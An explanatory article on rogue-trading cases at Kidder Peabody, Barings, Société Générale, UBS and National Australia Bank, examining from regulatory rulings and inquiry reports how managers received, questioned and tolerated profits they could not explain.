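# Why managers tolerate unexplained profits from star performers

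## What is the pattern, and what does a trading profit show?

In several of the largest trading scandals, before anyone found a loss, a trader reported profits that his stated business could not have produced, and his managers praised him, promoted him and raised his bonus. Kidder, Peabody & Co., a New York securities firm, paid its government bond trader Joseph Jett a bonus of $5,000 for 1991. For 1993, it paid him $9.3 million and named him its Man of the Year. It dismissed him in April 1994 over profits that did not exist. These figures come from *In the Matter of Orlando Joseph Jett* (2004), the final ruling on the case by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets.

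An unexplained profit is a reported gain that the trader's authorised activity, risk limits and market conditions cannot account for. It need not be large. Jérôme Kerviel, whose hidden bets cost the French bank Société Générale €4.9 billion, ranked only 15th of the 143 traders in his division by the profit he declared on the bank's own account in 2007. The bank's inspectors calculated this ranking afterwards in *Mission Green* (2008) and concluded that the profit was hard to reconcile with his job. Other traders better fit the term "star performer", which means an employee who is credited with results far above those of peers and is hard to replace. The official inquiry into the London merchant bank Barings said colleagues saw Nick Leeson, its futures trader in Singapore, as a "star performer", The Herald reported.

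### How a desk earns money

A trading desk is a small group of traders who deal in one family of assets. It earns part of its income by buying from clients at one price and selling to them at a slightly higher one. It may also make money on the assets it holds, if they gain more than they cost to finance.

Arbitrage means buying and selling equivalent assets at different prices, for a small gain at little risk. Jett's desk dealt in US Treasury bonds and in "strips", the separate interest and principal payments into which a dealer can split a bond. If the strips cost less than the whole bond, a dealer can buy them, sell the bond, and have the Federal Reserve Bank of New York reassemble the strips for delivery. In 1991 and 1992, an opportunity worth about $2,000 per $1 million was not unusual, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Orlando Joseph Jett* (1998), the earlier decision in the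 case, by administrative law judge Carol Fox Foelak.

Kerviel's desk had its own arbitrage in turbo warrants, which give the holder a bet on a share or an index and lapse if the price reaches a set level. When markets grew volatile in 2007, some competitors' turbos became underpriced. The desk bought them and sold index futures (contracts to trade the index at a fixed price on a later date) as a hedge. If the index opened low enough the next morning to cancel the warrant, the desk gained more on the futures than it had paid for the warrant. Société Générale's inspectors reconstructed these trades one by one and found that futures hedges with a face value of €916 million had earned about €5.5 million, or 0.6%.

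A directional position has nothing to offset it. A trader who buys €1 billion of index futures and holds them makes €50 million if the index rises 5% and loses €50 million if it falls 5%. Arbitrage can use the same contracts and differs only in having an offsetting trade, so a trader who invents an offsetting trade can make a directional bet look like arbitrage.

### From the trade to the bonus

At Kidder a trader typed each deal into a program called Government Trader and saw the effect on his profit and loss (P&L) within seconds. The details went to a second system, which tracked positions during the day and, at the close, revalued everything the desk still held at the latest prices, a step known as marking to market. In the evening a mainframe turned the results into ledgers and management reports. Daily P&L is therefore largely a valuation, and the cash may arrive weeks later or, as in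 Jett's case, never.

Banks divide the work of checking this figure. The front office (traders and their managers) earns the revenue, and the control functions (operations, finance, risk, compliance and audit) record and check what it does. Under Société Générale's procedures, the front office had to approve each day's P&L within two days and comment on any amount above €500,000, though a manager could delegate the approval to the trader. Operations staff recorded the trades and made first-line checks on earnings and positions. Every month the bank compared the front office's numbers with the accounts, and risk officers compared positions with their limits.

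A firm can do all of this properly without learning why a desk made money. A risk officer needs to know whether a position is inside its limit, and an accountant whether two sets of records agree. Kidder's internal auditors visited Jett's desk in August and September 1993. They confirmed that a mechanism for monitoring P&L existed but, as Judge Foelak recorded, did not test whether the P&L was right. Profit attribution, the check that does address the source, involves breaking a reported profit into client fees, market moves, new trades and so on, and then examining what is left over.

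The same figure determines pay. A bank sets aside part of a unit's profits as a bonus pool for its staff and managers, so one trader's reported gain can raise the pay of others in the unit. Jett's desk produced about 27% of the 1993 profits of a division with 700 employees, and Judge Foelak found that the bonuses of Jett's supervisors depended partly on his performance. Barings tied pay to profit more closely than most banks. A commentary in The Independent said it paid out half its profits each year as bonuses.

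### Why high profit at low risk needs an explanation

Suppose a trader finds a bond priced well above the sum of its pieces. He will buy the pieces and sell the bond as often as he can. Others who notice will do the same, and their trades will move the prices together until the gap is gone. This happens quickly in a liquid market, where many dealers watch the same prices and can trade at once, and the Treasury market is the most liquid in the world. Judge Foelak treated it as self-evident that profit potential usually rises and falls with risk.

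This presumption has exceptions. A desk can hold a real advantage for a while, through better systems, loyal clients or a product that rivals price badly. The cheap turbos at Société Générale were one such advantage. But someone can describe an advantage like this and estimate how much it should earn. The inspectors estimated that Kerviel's share of the turbo trade had earned about €3 million, while he had declared €25 million from it.

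When a desk reports high profit at low stated risk, it may have found a real opportunity, it may be taking more risk than it admits, or the profit figure may be wrong. Barings' managers had reason to check which was true. The government's statement on the inquiry, in Hansard (1995), described "extraordinarily high levels of apparent profitability" from supposed arbitrage that the bank regarded as free of risk. The Board of Banking Supervision, which conducted the inquiry, thought management should have recognized those profits as abnormal long before the collapse.

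### Three kinds of unexplained profit

**Fictitious profit** is recorded in a firm's books but never earned. Jett's came from a flaw in Government Trader. When he entered an instruction to exchange strips for a whole bond at a future date, the program recorded a sale of the strips at a price that included interest not yet earned. In a simplified example, strips are worth $100 million today, interest is 8% a year, and the exchange is dated 90 days ahead. The program would record a sale at about $102 million and an immediate profit of $2 million. That profit would then shrink by about $22,000 a day until it reached zero on the exchange date. The Federal Reserve paid nothing in these exchanges and accepted no instructions for future dates. To keep his total profit rising, Jett had to enter more and larger exchanges, dated further ahead. The SEC found that by the end of March 1994 the exchanges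 had added $338.7 million to the ledger, turning an actual loss of $74.7 million into a reported profit of $264 million.

**Unauthorised gain** is real money from risk that the trader had no permission to take. During 2007 Kerviel built directional positions against European share indices that reached €30 billion, on a desk with a market risk limit of €125 million. He made €1.5 billion, which was far too much to declare, so he entered fictitious trades to cancel most of it and reported €43 million for the year. He attributed €25 million of the reported profit to trading on the bank's own account, and about €22 million of that €25 million came from various unauthorised positions.

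**A masked loss** is an apparent gain that covers a deficit. By the end of 1994, Leeson had hidden losses of £208 million in an account numbered 88888 while reporting profits. Two months later the losses had reached £830 million. Kweku Adoboli, who worked on the exchange-traded funds desk of the Swiss bank UBS in London, lost $2.3 billion in trades he concealed from the bank. His case also shows some sign of unauthorised gain. Finextra's *UBS fined £29.7 million by FSA over rogue trading incident* reported that the British regulator criticised UBS for ignoring substantial profits that the desk's end-of-day risk positions could not explain.

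These categories overlap. Jett's fictitious profits also masked real losses, and Kerviel used part of his futures gains to cover €36 million lost on shares. But the distinction matters because a check on the cash would find something different in each case. Jett's profits involved no buyer and no payment. Kerviel's main account held a surplus of €1.3 billion at the end of 2007, which made no sense for a dealer in turbos. Leeson used exchange-traded futures, which require cash payments to the exchange as losses grow. In January 1995 the Bank for International Settlements passed on a rumour that Barings could not meet those payments.

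| Trader and firm | Years | Reported profit | Reward | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joseph Jett, Kidder Peabody | 1991–94 | $264m in all; $150.7m in 1993 | Bonuses of $5,000 (1991), $2.1m (1992) and $9.3m (1993) | $74.7m |
| Nick Leeson, Barings | Over two years, to February 1995 | "Extraordinarily high", from supposed arbitrage | £1m, by his own boast | £830m |
| Jérôme Kerviel, Société Générale | 2005 to January 2008 | €7m in 2006; €43m in 2007 | €60,000 for 2006; reportedly €300,000 for 2007 | €4.9bn |
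| Kweku Adoboli, UBS | To September 2011 | Rising desk revenue | — | $2.3bn |

The rewards are the least reliable figures here. Leeson's is what he told colleagues, according to The Independent's *Barings dealer's £1m boast*. Kerviel's come from International Business Times' *SocGen controls lacked depth*, which adds that he had asked for €600,000 for 2007. The losses are not quite comparable either. Kidder's parent, General Electric, took a $350 million pre-tax charge, but most of it removed profits that Kidder had recorded but never made.

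### Not knowing, not asking, consenting

A manager who does not know either never saw information that would raise a doubt, or investigated seriously and was deceived. A manager who does not ask has seen enough to doubt the profit, but does not pursue the doubt or accepts an answer that does not explain the profit. A manager who consents knows that the profit is false or the trading unauthorised, and lets it continue.

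Traders and managers have opposite reasons to misrepresent what managers knew. Traders can defend themselves by showing that their managers consented, while managers can protect their reputations by showing that they didn't know. Jett maintained that Kidder knew of his method and approved it. Judge Foelak rejected this and found only that the firm had failed to follow up on questions people had raised. According to Mediapart, Kerviel insisted from the start that his superiors were well aware of his excesses, which they denied to investigators.

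A manager can also knowingly tolerate a minor breach while being unaware of a major one. Société Générale's inspectors concluded that none of Kerviel's superiors knew the size of his hidden positions. But they also found that his first manager had tolerated smaller directional bets, opened and closed within the day, which had nothing to do with his assignment.

### How the cases came to be known

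At Kidder, the discovery began in late February 1994, when the head of Jett's division asked his assistant to find out where the ever-growing profits came from. Within about a month, the assistant had traced more than $300 million to the exchanges with the Federal Reserve. At Société Générale, it began in January 2008, when a routine calculation of regulatory capital showed eight implausibly large trades with a single broker. Kerviel then named a different counterparty. Colleagues decided to telephone it on a Saturday, and the trade turned out to be fictitious. The Barings case became public when the bank collapsed, and the government announced an inquiry the next day. According to the Swiss regulator FINMA (2012), UBS discovered Adoboli's trading in mid-September 2011. A criminal court convicted him of fraud, and the British regulator fined the bank £29.7 million (FSA, *Final Notice*, 2012).

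The resulting record is detailed, but much of it comes from parties with something at stake, such as Société Générale, which inspected itself. The two Jett rulings drew on sworn testimony and cross-examination, and both found that he intended to deceive. Judge Foelak held in 1998 that the antifraud provisions did not cover his conduct, but the Commission overruled her on that point in 2004.

A larger limitation is that public investigations follow failures. On 31 December 2007 Kerviel had no hidden index positions left and was €1.5 billion ahead. If he had stopped there, his bank would have had an unexplained surplus and probably no reason to publish an inquiry. Nobody publishes reports on unexplained profits that proved legitimate, or on managers who asked early and ended the matter quickly, so these cases cannot show how often an unexplained profit is illegitimate. Société Générale did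 search its other trading businesses for Kerviel's techniques and found no second case, but that search would have missed anyone who used different ones.

Investigators also look for warnings knowing that a fraud took place. Société Générale's inspectors counted 74 alerts about Kerviel's trades, 39 of them directly linked to the fraud. It is hard to say how much those alerts would have stood out at the time without the same count for an honest trader on an equally busy desk.

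## What did managers at Kidder Peabody and Barings do with profits they could not explain?

At least seven people at Kidder Peabody asked questions about Joseph Jett's trading during 1993: two people who had to find the securities for his transactions, two accountants, one person who measured risk, the head of his division and that man's assistant. At the end of the year the firm awarded Jett $9.3 million. His managers were not simply indifferent, so to understand the case we need to know which questions they asked and what sort of answer satisfied them.

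### Mullin and the first good year

Jett joined Kidder in July 1991 at a salary of $75,000, after Morgan Stanley and First Boston had both let him go. He lost money in his first month of trading. The strips desk had a target of $1 million a month, and in October Melvin Mullin, who ran the government bond desk, gave Jett a negative review for contributing too little. The SEC's 1998 decision describes the profits Jett reported after that and how the firm responded.

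| Period | Reported profit | Bonus | What managers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 1991 | $787,000 | $5,000 | Gave him a negative review |
| 1992 | $32.5m | $2.1m | Doubled his salary and made him a senior vice president |
| 1993 | $150.7m | $9.3m | Made him head of the government desk, raised his limits, named him Man of the Year |
| January–March 1994 | $80.1m | — | Investigated, then dismissed him in April |

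Jett's false profits came from exchanges of strips for bonds that he entered in Government Trader, Kidder's trading program. When he gave an exchange a future date, the program immediately credited him with interest that nobody had yet earned. The credit was larger if the bond was bigger, the interest rate was higher or the date was later. It shrank over time, so he had to keep entering new exchanges. Until November 1992 he could date them no more than five business days ahead. An upgrade then let him choose any date, and he dated some as far as 203 days ahead. He could also cancel an exchange before it fell due by entering its opposite, which Kidder's staff called pairing off. From September 1993 he cancelled more than nine in ten this way.

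The SEC found that in June 1992 Mullin rated Jett "outstanding" and called him "one of the best STRIPS traders in the business". Mullin was well placed to detect the false profit because he had designed Government Trader with a programmer named Mike Benatar. He and Jett often talked about the program's screens, hedging and customers, but according to Judge Foelak they never discussed settlement dates, the one detail on which the profit depended. Mullin received a daily journal that listed those dates but noticed nothing much wrong in it, and he did not read the trade tickets. He believed that Jett was winning new customers and using the program to spot arbitrage, and he may have accepted this explanation more readily because he had designed the program.

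Judge Foelak was lenient about this period. She noted that Kidder had expected $1 million a month from Jett in 1992, so his profits were roughly in line with expectations for most of Mullin's time in charge. But the $32.5 million Jett reported was nearly three times the $12 million expected for the year, and his real trading lost almost $8 million.

### Cerullo raises the limits

In February 1993 Mullin moved to another part of the firm and Jett took over his job, reporting to Edward Cerullo, head of the fixed income division. By April Jett had booked more profit than in all of 1992. Cerullo conceded at the hearing that nothing in the market explained the increase from 1992 to 1993. He also testified that steep rises were not unusual in fixed income trading, and he accepted Jett's account of where the money came from.

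Jett broke his capital limits in the spring and summer, and Cerullo approved higher ones without questioning him in any depth about the source of the profits. The SEC found that the new limits exceeded Kidder's guidelines for other traders. Cerullo also approved large futures positions. By the middle of 1993, the positions in Jett's ledger made up 19.5% of Kidder's assets and 6.8% of the assets of its parent, General Electric. Some of these assets were imaginary, since Kidder did not own all the securities that Jett had entered for exchange. The breaches gave Cerullo a reason to find out how Jett's desk made its money, but he seems to have read them as a sign that a successful trader needed more room.

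Cerullo did ask questions during the year, mostly through subordinates. According to Judge Foelak, he worried that Jett might be taking too much risk, and he wanted to be able to reproduce the results if Jett left. Both motives rest on the assumption that the profits were real.

### The people who asked

The desk that financed Kidder's holdings and borrowed the securities it had to deliver had the most accurate suspicion. In spring 1993 Jim Rizzi, who dealt with Jett there, complained to his manager, Brian Finkelstein, about the volume of the exchanges. Rizzi would gather a large quantity of strips to be turned into a bond, and Jett would split the same bond again a few days later. Other exchanges stayed on the books for weeks but never took place. Rizzi asked whether these were paper trades with no customers, which was close to the truth.

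Rizzi and Finkelstein took the matter to Cerullo's assistant, David Bernstein, who looked into it and assured them that Jett's trades and customers were real. Finkelstein kept asking through 1993 how Jett could be making so much. Bernstein replied that he had looked into it and was satisfied, and that Cerullo knew about the trading. But Cerullo knew about it largely from Bernstein. Each man relied on the other's confidence, while to their subordinates it looked as though both had checked.

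Rizzi also had written evidence in the "Red Books", large red calendars in which Jett's staff had listed coming exchanges since the start of 1993 so that Rizzi could plan for them. By May they included a $200 million exchange entered 29 weeks ahead. The Federal Reserve took no advance orders, so there was no economic reason to enter one that early. Bernstein testified that he did not know of the Red Books' use before 1994, but Judge Foelak believed Rizzi, who remembered Bernstein looking through them in 1993.

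In May 1993 an accountant, Charles Fiumefreddo, came across the exchanges while listing trades that had not yet settled, so that Kidder could leave them off its balance sheet. He told Bernstein, and in several conversations in May and June the two asked Jett the right question, which was whether the exchanges affected profit and loss.

Jett answered that the program priced the strips so that their total equaled the price of the bond plus accrued interest. This was true, and it described the flaw. In the bond market, "accrued interest" means interest up to the settlement date, so a later settlement date adds more interest to the price. Bernstein took it to mean interest up to the day of the trade and concluded that the exchanges had no effect on profit. He wrote this up in a one-page memo, which he did not show to Cerullo, and relied on it until March 1994. Judge Foelak found his misunderstanding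 surprising. She also found that Jett had not lied in these conversations, although he knew that Bernstein had misunderstood and let the misunderstanding continue.

Bernstein had never been a trader, and he conceded that he could have found the distortion in May if he had asked different questions. He could also have asked for a demonstration, since choosing a bond, entering an exchange and seeing the new profit on the screen took between 10 and 14 seconds.

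The SEC found that by the end of July 1993, Jett's open instructions called for delivering more of one strip than existed. Between then and March 1994, his month-end instructions for one bond due in 2014 required up to 3.8 times the stripped principal outstanding. The Treasury reported the amount outstanding, but nobody at Kidder seems to have compared that figure with his instructions until the firm's investigators reconstructed the trading.

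In the second half of the year Cerullo told Barry Finer, the division's risk manager, to ask Jett where the profits came from. Jett named three sources of roughly equal size: the margin between buying and selling prices on customer business, arbitrage between strips and bonds, and trades on the gaps between different maturities and interest rates. All three were ordinary business for such a desk, so his answer was easy to accept. Finer, who monitored the overall risk of positions and never reviewed Jett's individual trades, passed it on to Cerullo without being able to tell whether any of the three had earned what Jett claimed. In 1993 the exchanges had nine times the dollar value of Jett's real trading, which lost $47.5 million including interest.

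Jett gave other people similar answers. He told a Kidder accountant that whichever way interest rates moved, his desk was "on the right side of the spread relations". He told the internal auditors that trades dated one to three months ahead made up about 30% of his activity, which understated the share. The auditors warned management that the other party to such trades might lack the capital to complete them, although the other party was the Federal Reserve. They also recommended that each trader have his own password for Government Trader, but Jett rejected the idea as impractical.

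From September 1993, Kidder had its own reason to welcome forward trades, which settle at a later date. It was seeking a line of credit and wanted to report fewer assets, and its new rules kept unsettled trades off the balance sheet. Cerullo planned to cut the strips inventory by about $5 billion, partly through such trades, and put Bernstein in charge. New exchanges rose from $50 billion in August to $664 billion the following March. A pattern that had puzzled Rizzi in the spring now helped the division meet its targets. Cerullo knew that Jett was making forward trades but testified that he did not know they were exchanges with the Federal Reserve. The papers for the committee that monitored the balance sheet referred to billions of dollars of unusual strips sales, but Cerullo said that the data on the exchanges was "buried in a two inch thick packet".

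### Four weeks in March 1994

Reported profits rose even faster in January and February 1994, and Cerullo asked Bernstein to look into them again. Bernstein worked from a list of unsettled trades that Kidder had been producing since September, and this time he noticed that the profits had grown in step with the exchanges that Jett was cancelling and re-entering.

After Bernstein traced the profits to the exchanges, Jett gave Cerullo different reasons. He said the back office needed more time to obtain the strips, that Bernstein had told him to roll trades forward to shrink the balance sheet, and that he had entered exchanges to recoup what this had cost him. Cerullo understood from the last reason that Jett had always known that entering an exchange on the screen produced a profit. He told Jett to remove the positions. Jett agreed but did not, so Cerullo had Bernstein and Finer remove them,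 and a loss of over $300 million appeared in the ledger.

Judge Foelak doubted that closer reading of the firm's reports would have exposed Jett much sooner. A single exchange could appear as 62 separate entries, and Bernstein had already looked at the right subject in May 1993 and reached the wrong conclusion. These are fair reasons to be wary of hindsight, but Bernstein was no more of a trader in March 1994 than he had been in May. By then the sums were far larger, and he was trying to find out where the profit came from instead of whether an accounting entry was neutral. The SEC similarly observed that the reviews Cerullo ordered had looked at matters such as excessive risk but never at whether the profits were real, and that a supervisor must also check whether the facts support the answers.

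Judge Foelak wrote that Kidder's inaction in 1993 increased Jett's gains by roughly $6.67 million, the part of his 1993 bonus that the firm paid.

Kidder hired the law firm Davis, Polk & Wardwell to investigate, with help from General Electric's auditors. Their findings, published in August 1994, became known as the Lynch report. The audit manager who supervised the reconstruction of Jett's trading testified that Jett's false profits and real results had a strong negative correlation (−0.87), meaning that he tended to enter more exchanges when his real trading went badly. The inquiry is weaker evidence of what the managers knew than a contested hearing, because their employer paid for it. Judge Foelak gave no weight to the law firm's notes of its interviews with Bernstein, which recorded only the note-takers' impressions.

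### Did his superiors know?

Jett said in his defence that he had hidden nothing. He said he had told Mullin, Cerullo, Bernstein and an auditor what he was doing, that the firm's documents showed it, and that his managers had profited from it. He claimed that Bernstein and Fiumefreddo had approved the accounting in 1993 and set a 90-day limit on the exchanges.

Several facts helped Jett's case. The Red Books lay open on Rizzi's desk. Jett had entered no false prices into Government Trader. He kept his pay in an account at Kidder, where the firm could freeze it and eventually did. His managers' bonuses depended partly on his results. Cerullo's bonus was $11.4 million for 1992 and $15.4 million for 1993. Judge Foelak acknowledged that some of this could suggest, on the surface, that management knew.

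She and the SEC both concluded that it did not. The Commission reasoned that Mullin and Cerullo, as experienced traders, would have seen immediately that an administrative exchange of equivalent securities could not earn anything. It also thought it highly implausible that many staff would have understood the scheme and let hundreds of millions of dollars in imaginary profit build up until its inevitable exposure. Jett had given colleagues other explanations for his profits. He relied on a computer diary, but many of the entries that supported him were missing from the copy he had left at Kidder. When the firm's chief financial officer questioned him in April 1994, Jett said he had only "presumed" that Cerullo knew his approach and admitted that they had never discussed the precise strategy.

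That admission is the strongest of these points. The argument from inevitable exposure is weaker than it looks, because it holds only if managers think beyond their next bonus. But Cerullo's behaviour fits ignorance better than consent. A manager who had consented to the scheme would hardly have kept sending people to ask about it, and once Cerullo had Bernstein's findings, he took them to the chief executive and had the positions removed.

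The Commission added that even if Jett's supervisors had ordered the scheme, he would still be responsible for it. Jett, who is Black, also alleged racial discrimination at Kidder and in the proceedings, and the Commission found no evidence of it.

Other bodies were less clear. The United States Attorney's Office investigated but did not prosecute. In 1998 an arbitration panel refused Jett the roughly $2.9 million in deferred bonus he claimed. Two of the three arbitrators also refused Kidder any money from Jett, while the third would have awarded the firm $60 million. The panel made no formal findings, so its decision does not settle what anyone knew.

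Judge Foelak and the Commission disagreed about whether Jett had violated the antifraud provisions, which apply to deception connected with the purchase or sale of securities. Judge Foelak held that Jett had meant to defraud Kidder, but that his exchanges were neither purchases nor sales and that nobody on the other side of his real trades had been deceived. She found him liable only for the false entries in the firm's books. The Commission held that the connection was sufficient because the scheme had led Kidder to buy strips for some of the exchanges and to trust Jett with more and more capital for real trading. The sanctions stayed almost the same: a bar from the industry, repayment of $8.21 million and a $200,000 penalty.

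Mullin and Cerullo settled charges that they had failed to reasonably supervise Jett. Mullin accepted a three-month suspension from the industry, another three months without supervisory duties and a $25,000 penalty. Cerullo accepted a one-year ban on supervising anyone and a $50,000 penalty, about a third of one percent of his 1993 bonus. He had resigned in July 1994, and Kidder had reduced his severance pay to recover what he had earned from Jett's results. Neither the regulator nor the firm accused the two men of taking part in the scheme.

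### Barings and the "turbo arbitrageur"

Nick Leeson's managers at Barings also had an explanation for his profits. The same futures contract on Japanese shares traded in both Singapore and Japan, and a quick trader could profit from brief price differences between the two, a practice called arbitrage. Many firms could do this, so it was hard to see why Barings should earn so much more from it than they did. Its managers attributed the higher profits to Leeson himself. One of them described him to the official inquiry as "a turbo arbitrageur", The Independent reported.

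Leeson never made money trading in his three years in Singapore. The Independent, citing the inquiry's findings, put his losses at £21 million in 1993, £185 million in 1994 and £619 million in the first two months of 1995. Throughout, he reported profits to London. In 1994 his hidden losses were larger than the whole bank's reported profit. Barings at times credited the Singapore operation with as much as a fifth of its published profits, according to IIA-Australia, an internal auditors' body, though this figure needs some caution because it comes from a secondary account.

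Barings examined its Singapore office in the summer of 1994. Leeson both traded and ran the back office that settled the trades, which let him hide his losses, and the internal audit that August called for him to stop supervising the accounts immediately. But the auditor, James Baker, also advised keeping Leeson for as long as possible to protect the bank's profits. In a passage quoted by The Independent, Baker wrote that losing him to a competitor "would speed erosion of Barings Futures Singapore's profitability". Cerullo had worried in much the same way about losing Jett, but keeping the trader was the greater danger at both firms.

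The Independent reported that high-level meetings about Singapore began in October 1994 but led to no action, and that Leeson avoided executives who wanted him to explain what he was doing. He also lied to the external auditors and falsified trading reports to the Singapore exchange authorities.

Some colleagues were uneasy about the growth in Leeson's trading. An unnamed source told the South China Morning Post that the Tokyo office, which had been supervising him, asked London to take over. The source said Leeson had been a good trader without making outstanding amounts, and then "the volumes started to shoot up". Responsibility passed from Baring Securities to the group's banking arm, Baring Brothers, which had far less experience of the derivatives he traded. The source was speaking after the collapse and had reason to distance Tokyo from Leeson, but if the account is right, concern about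 his trading led Barings to move him under people less able to understand it.

### The cash that London sent

Margin calls, the demands for cash that futures exchanges make on losing contracts, gave Barings evidence that Kidder lacked. In arbitrage between two exchanges, a loss on one comes with a similar gain on the other. The trader must still put down deposits on both, and payments may not arrive on the same day, but the need for cash should stay modest and not keep growing.

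Barings sent £760 million to Singapore, more than twice its capital. Senior managers thought they were financing an essentially riskless strategy. The money was meant to cover clients' positions as well as the bank's own, which may partly explain the managers' tolerance. The Independent reported that nobody fully reconciled the money with either set of positions.

Barings managers did not take their concerns to the regulator, the Bank of England. Eddie George, the Bank's governor, told members of Parliament that nobody had informed it of the critical audit of August 1994, The Independent reported. The Bank had also not heard about the concern raised at a special risk committee meeting in London on 27 January 1995, a month before the collapse. George said that advancing such sums without telling the Bank was a criminal offence.

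### Two inquiries, two views of what London knew

The Board of Banking Supervision published its *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* in July 1995. Opening a debate on the report, Lord Eatwell listed Leeson's unauthorised and concealed trading as the first cause of the collapse and "a total management failure" as the second (Hansard, 1995). On this view, managers failed to recognise the size of Leeson's profits and his demands for cash as warning signs.

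Later that year, Singapore's Ministry of Finance published its own report, written by Michael Lim and Nicky Tan of the accounting firm Price Waterhouse. It portrayed the managers as much better informed than the earlier inquiries had. Baring Securities received daily details of the margin calls on all the Singapore trades, including the unauthorised ones, according to Risk.net's *Baring Securities had full details of Leeson trades, says Singapore report*. Another Risk.net article, *Barings Report Attacks 'Institutional Incompetence'*, says the findings contrasted heavily with those of the earlier inquiries.

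Kidder's managers could receive the 62-line entries without understanding them, because extracting Jett's profit from the reports took long calculation. The margin calls from Singapore were easier to understand, because each was a demand for money that somebody had to pay. It is therefore hard to believe that Barings' managers saw nothing to raise a doubt, but the evidence does not establish that they knew the trading was unauthorised.

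Each inquiry also had a reason to protect an institution in its own country. The Board of Banking Supervision belonged to the Bank of England, which had supervised Barings. Singapore had a futures exchange to protect, and before either inquiry's report appeared, The Independent wrote that some saw Singapore's criticism of the London executives as an attempt to shift responsibility away from Singapore. Britain's securities regulator later opened disciplinary investigations into Barings' former chairman, Peter Baring, his deputy, Andrew Tuckey, and at least five other executives, The Independent reported.

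## Why did later banks, forewarned, miss the same sign?

By the end of 1995, official inquiries had criticised Barings' managers for failing to question abnormal profits. National Australia Bank, the largest in its country, still lost A$360 million on currency options, which give the holder a right to buy or sell a currency at a set price. According to Rajwade's *Internal control of derivatives* (2004), the bank announced a loss of half that size in early 2004 and then found the rest. Its four currency options traders had increased their exposure to the US dollar in late 2003 and lost heavily when the dollar fell. The traders went undetected for up to three months, until junior staff alerted management, according to The Irish Times' *NAB traders exploited loopholes*.

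The bank's managers had plenty of earlier warnings. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises the country's banks, had raised concerns about risk management with the board in January 2003, according to Financial Standard's *APRA raised risk management concerns in January 2003* (2004). APRA's report on the losses, which the bank released in March 2004, blamed complacent and unquestioning line managers who had ignored signals from the bank's own market risk system, according to Risk.net's *NAB releases Apra report*. In the summary given by BBC News' *Australian watchdog condemns NAB* (2004), APRA's view was that the bank had put profit before probity.

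PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), the accounting firm the bank hired to investigate, blamed weak risk controls and inadequate supervision by management, according to *NAB publishes report on options losses*, also from Risk.net. PwC wrote that management's "principal focus" in overseeing the desk had been on "the reported results", as quoted in Crikey's *Confusing message from Standard & Poors*. By these accounts, managers watched the desk's results and paid too little attention to warnings about its risks.

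Catherine Walter, one of the bank's directors, told the board in a letter of 3 March 2004 that it could not present PwC's report to the market as independent. The Parliament of Australia has made the letter public. Walter had a stake too, because the board's own oversight was in question. Her objection matters less because APRA reached many of the same conclusions two weeks after PwC.

### Kerviel's sixfold profit

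At Société Générale, Jérôme Kerviel's profits were conspicuous. He declared €7 million for 2006 and €43 million for 2007. The bank's inspectors calculated that in 2007 he produced 59% of his desk's earnings, although he was one of seven people under its manager, and 27% of the earnings of Delta One, the larger unit to which the desk belonged. The inspectors faulted four levels of management, from the desk manager up to the head of arbitrage, because none of them had examined his activity in detail or asked anyone else to.

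The growth around Kerviel partly excuses his managers. Excluding his trades, Delta One's earnings rose from €37 million to €116 million in a year, so a large increase did not by itself make him unusual. Trading volumes doubled during 2007. The front office had grown from 4 people to 23 in two years, and the operations staff who supported it were short-handed. The inspectors concluded from their interviews that the managers had lost track of the size of the orders and did not know in detail what their traders did.

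This explains why nobody noticed every trade, but it is a poor explanation for why managers ignored the annual result. Kerviel's earnings grew twice as fast as his unit's, and €25 million of them supposedly came from an arbitrage he had begun only in July. Without searching thousands of trades, a manager could have asked how one new activity had earned so much in six months.

### Tolerated bets and a vacant post

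Kerviel's first manager had known for years that he was trading beyond his role. From November 2004 the two exchanged emails about "spiel", the desk's word for intraday directional bets. The manager tolerated these bets even though Kerviel was too junior to be making them. The inspectors found no formal record of any limit that the manager had set on them.

In July 2005 the manager discovered that Kerviel had held about €10 million of shares in the insurer Allianz overnight without a hedge. He reprimanded Kerviel but put nothing on record. At about the same time, Kerviel was entering his first fictitious trades to hide such positions, and the manager did not notice them. The informal arrangement probably made them harder to spot, because once a manager has agreed to some unauthorised bets, another one is no longer a sign that something is badly wrong.

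The manager resigned in January 2007 and left two weeks later. Nobody replaced him until April. In the meantime the desk's most senior trader approved most of the monthly earnings without effective control, and in March Kerviel approved the earnings of his own main account. By the end of that month he had built a hidden position of about €5.5 billion in futures on the DAX, the main German share index.

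The new manager came from the structured transactions business and had no specific knowledge of trading. He checked each day that the desk's net position stayed inside its €125 million limit, and the inspectors thought he did this satisfactorily. The check did not expose Kerviel because his fictitious trades made the net position look small. The bank had one program that showed where profits and losses came from and another that listed every trade. The manager did not consult them regularly, and the inspectors believed that he would have detected the fraud if he had. He told the inspectors that he trusted his traders to answer questions from him and from the control functions.

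The desk manager's superior, the head of Delta One, knew that the manager was inexperienced and that the desk monitored its risks badly. But he gave him no written instructions before November 2007 and did not check how he supervised the desk. Both men were busy with other projects, and they thought turbos, the desk's largest source of profit, needed the least attention because the business seemed to carry the lowest operational risk in the unit.

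### What each manager received

The inspectors worked out which managers had received each warning during 2007. The main ones were as follows.

| Signal | Who had it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Declared earnings of €43m | Four levels, up to the head of arbitrage | Requested no detailed examination |
| Accounting discrepancies, April and May | Head of Delta One and his superior | Did not react, though Kerviel's explanations were incoherent |
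| Two loans of €500m to Kerviel's main account, July | Head of Delta One | Asked only whether Kerviel needed to renew them |
| A €10m breach of the desk's risk limit, October | Desk manager and head of Delta One | Did not investigate the cause |
| Two letters from the Eurex exchange, November | Desk manager | Paid them too little attention |
| Brokerage costs of €6.2m on the main account | Desk manager and two levels above | Did not analyse them in depth |
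| Cash surplus of €1.3bn, end of December | Desk manager | Did not analyse the daily cash balances |
| Reluctance to take holidays | Desk manager and head of Delta One | Raised it four times, then accepted his reasons |

Some of these signals were weaker than they look now. The daily cash balance mixed share purchases, loans and trading gains, so nobody could read a trader's profit from it. Other Delta One accounts at times showed balances as large as Kerviel's, but his was unusual for someone who was supposed to be trading turbos. A comparable account that traded turbos in Germany had an average negative balance of €110 million in 2007, while Kerviel's needed about €1 billion throughout June and July. When the head of Delta One heard about the two loans and asked about renewing them, Kerviel replied that a client had repaid a product and he no longer needed the money. That didn't explain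 why a turbo trader had needed €1 billion in the first place.

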